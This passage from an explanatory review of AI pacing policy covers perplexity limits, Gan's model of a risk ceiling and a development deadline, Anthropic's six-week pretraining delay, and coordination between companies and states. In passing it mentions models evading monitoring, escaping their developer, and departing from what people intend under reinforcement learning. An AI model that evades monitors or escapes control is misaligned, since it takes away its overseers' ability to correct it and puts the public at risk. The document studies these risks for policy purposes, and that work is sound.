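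Kaplan also thinks developers could game the number at almost no cost, by changing training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Developers could surely make such a model extremely capable, but it would be bad at predicting ordinary text.

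The remaining drawback is that if only pretraining has a limit, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A trigger that companies can avoid by switching to a riskier method could leave people worse off than no trigger.

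Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that the capabilities of open-weight models whose base models had the same perplexity rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If leading companies' models behave the same way, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that they do, and companies facing a limit would presumably try harder to get around it.

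Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still think a limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing down. They consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, because it is at least a number. Kaplan would track perplexity alongside the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Several measures together should be harder to game than one, but they also create more room for argument when one has passed its limit and the others haven't.

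### A ceiling on risk and a deadline on delay

All these triggers stand in for what people care about, the chance of catastrophe. Gan considers a regulator who could limit that chance directly. The regulator promises a risk ceiling, which caps the chance of catastrophe in any month, and a development deadline, which limits how late each level of capability may arrive so that a rival can't overtake. Gan shows that whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows.

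In the model, the monthly hazard is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

F is the capability of the best model, h(F) is the danger of operating that model, k(F) is the danger of each step up to a stronger one, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. A pause removes the danger of new steps but not the danger from the existing model, so a pause that adds no safety knowledge can make people less safe.

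Gan takes the numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgements. At full speed, 18 months pass between AI that fully automates programming and AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of losing control along the way. The leading country can delay by up to 12 months, which makes the deadline 30 months. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard from operation alone would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety knowledge, S, has to reach at least ln 57, or about 4.05. If all computing power went into safety research, S would grow by about 0.236 a month and reach 4.05 in 17.2 months. If safety research is less than 17.2/30, or about 57%, as productive as Gan estimates, no policy can meet both the hazard ceiling and the deadline.

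Gan also constructs a policy that works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the estimate. The developer spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original path a year late. By then, computing power has grown so much that the path needs only an eighth of it, and the rest can be used for safety research. Under this policy, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can't say whether any policy works.

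Three checks decide whether a pause of a given length, starting on a given date, keeps both promises:

1. The hazard has not passed the ceiling before the pause begins.
2. The existing model stays under the ceiling during the pause.
3. The pause is long enough for safety research to hold every later model under the ceiling, and no longer than the deadline allows.

The checks can leave a narrow window for starting a pause. In one of Gan's cases, stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive, but half of what researchers learn early stops being useful later. With a ceiling of 0.15 a month, a 12-month pause passes only if it starts between month 13.5 and month 15.8. An earlier pause fails because too much of the knowledge fades before the strongest models arrive, and a later one fails because the hazard has already exceeded the ceiling. With the much stricter ceiling of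 about 0.05 that Gan uses elsewhere, no starting date passes, because even an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months.

This makes "early enough" harder to achieve than it sounds. In Gan's scenario, capability goes through the upper half of its range in a 2.3-month window during the last three months. A developer that tests its models every three months, which is more often than most developers commit to in their frameworks, would have roughly a one-in-four chance of running no test in that window. The earliest possible trigger isn't always best, however, because research on current models may not apply to later ones.

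The obvious weakness is that nobody can measure the hazard. Independent assessors would have to estimate the monthly chance of catastrophe, and forecasters can't defend such estimates to one another. Gan notes that other forecasters and surveys put the overall risk at between 5% and 25% instead of 75%. Scaling the risk and the ceiling down together doesn't change the results, but a regulator with a fixed ceiling would get a different answer depending on whose estimate it used.

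The model does give researchers a better question to study, namely how productive safety work is. As with maxmin expected utility, the regulator plans for the worst value it can't rule out, but here the question is narrow and partly testable, so evidence can raise that value. If researchers could show that safety work is at least as productive as Gan's estimate, keeping both promises would mean giving up about 4% of services instead of 13%.

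### A six-week delay

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development. On 30 November, he announced in a second essay that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it then had, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

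Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the AI Futures Project's model probably understates this a little. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. But the delay's main purpose was to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and six weeks of work on those could matter even if progress hardly slows. By Gan's reasoning, the value of a pause lies in what people learn during it.

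The delay falls short as a trigger, though. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, but only the company can judge what is satisfactory. Although an outsider with access could check that no training run started before January, nobody outside the company can check whether one should start then without a published standard.

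Amodei's other measure, which is closer to a specific rule, bars a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve later models for a fixed period after finishing it. Anthropic will try 14 days, and Amodei suggests a legal minimum of 60 to 90. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. By these estimates, waiting two weeks after every model would delay automation more than waiting six weeks before a single model.

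The waiting period also specifies a clear action, and anyone with access can check whether enough time has passed. Its weak point is the phrase "significantly more capable", because a company could release a series of small improvements, none of them significant, and never have to wait. Lifland's estimates for the longer period generously assume that it applies to every incremental improvement, so a law would need to cover nearly all of them to have the same effect.

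### What happens when a trigger is met?

A trigger usually binds one company, while the danger may come from several. Suppose four companies each have a model with the same dangerous ability, and each runs its own test that catches the danger 80% of the time. If a single release does the full harm, everybody is safe only if all four tests work, and the probability of that is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. This is below the 0.43 needed for safeguards to beat a halt in the controllable state, even though each test's 80% detection rate is nearly twice that threshold. If the companies share results and all stop when any one test finds the danger, the probability rises to 1 − 0.2⁴, or more than 0.99. These figures assume that the tests fail independently. If the tests shared the same blind spot, both probabilities would be closer to 0.8.

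Mengesha argues that current frameworks are poorly suited to coordinating responses across organizations. Companies have clear internal triggers, but each trigger covers one type of hazard and sets off a response inside one company. A model might escape from its developer and then fail to improve itself, or an attack on computer networks might disable a biology laboratory's safety systems. Neither case fits neatly under any company's trigger. When something like this happens, the companies, cloud providers and agencies involved will be discussing their plans with each other for the first time.

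Other dangerous fields have rules, set in advance, for who contacts whom in an emergency. International health rules require governments to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so officials don't have to agree on terms during an accident. For AI, the plans in Mengesha's proposed registry would include the threshold at which each company or agency would act, and the money and staff it had set aside. Companies might also post a bond that they lose if their trigger is met and they do nothing. The bond would change a company's behaviour only if it were worth more than the company could earn by carrying on, which for a leading developer is far more than SB 53's maximum fine.

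Mengesha also draws on laboratory games about climate change, in which players must jointly pay to stay below a catastrophic threshold. Cooperation collapses when players don't know where the threshold lies, even if they want to cooperate and understand the stakes. With a published trigger, companies would know when the others intend to stop, but not where the real danger begins.

The problem is harder between countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that must each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. If both states think a catastrophe would be far worse for them than losing the race, each pauses out of self-interest. If both think losing would be worse, they race whatever the risk. In between, each prefers a joint pause but won't risk pausing alone. An agreed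 trigger could help in that middle case, because each state could promise to pause on a sign that the other could also see.

Such a sign would have to be visible from abroad, which favours computing power over test results or perplexity. A foreign inspector can find a data centre and count its chips, but would have to trust the other side's laboratories for almost everything else. Rival states could therefore verify computing power most easily, although it is the weakest of these indicators of how dangerous a model is.
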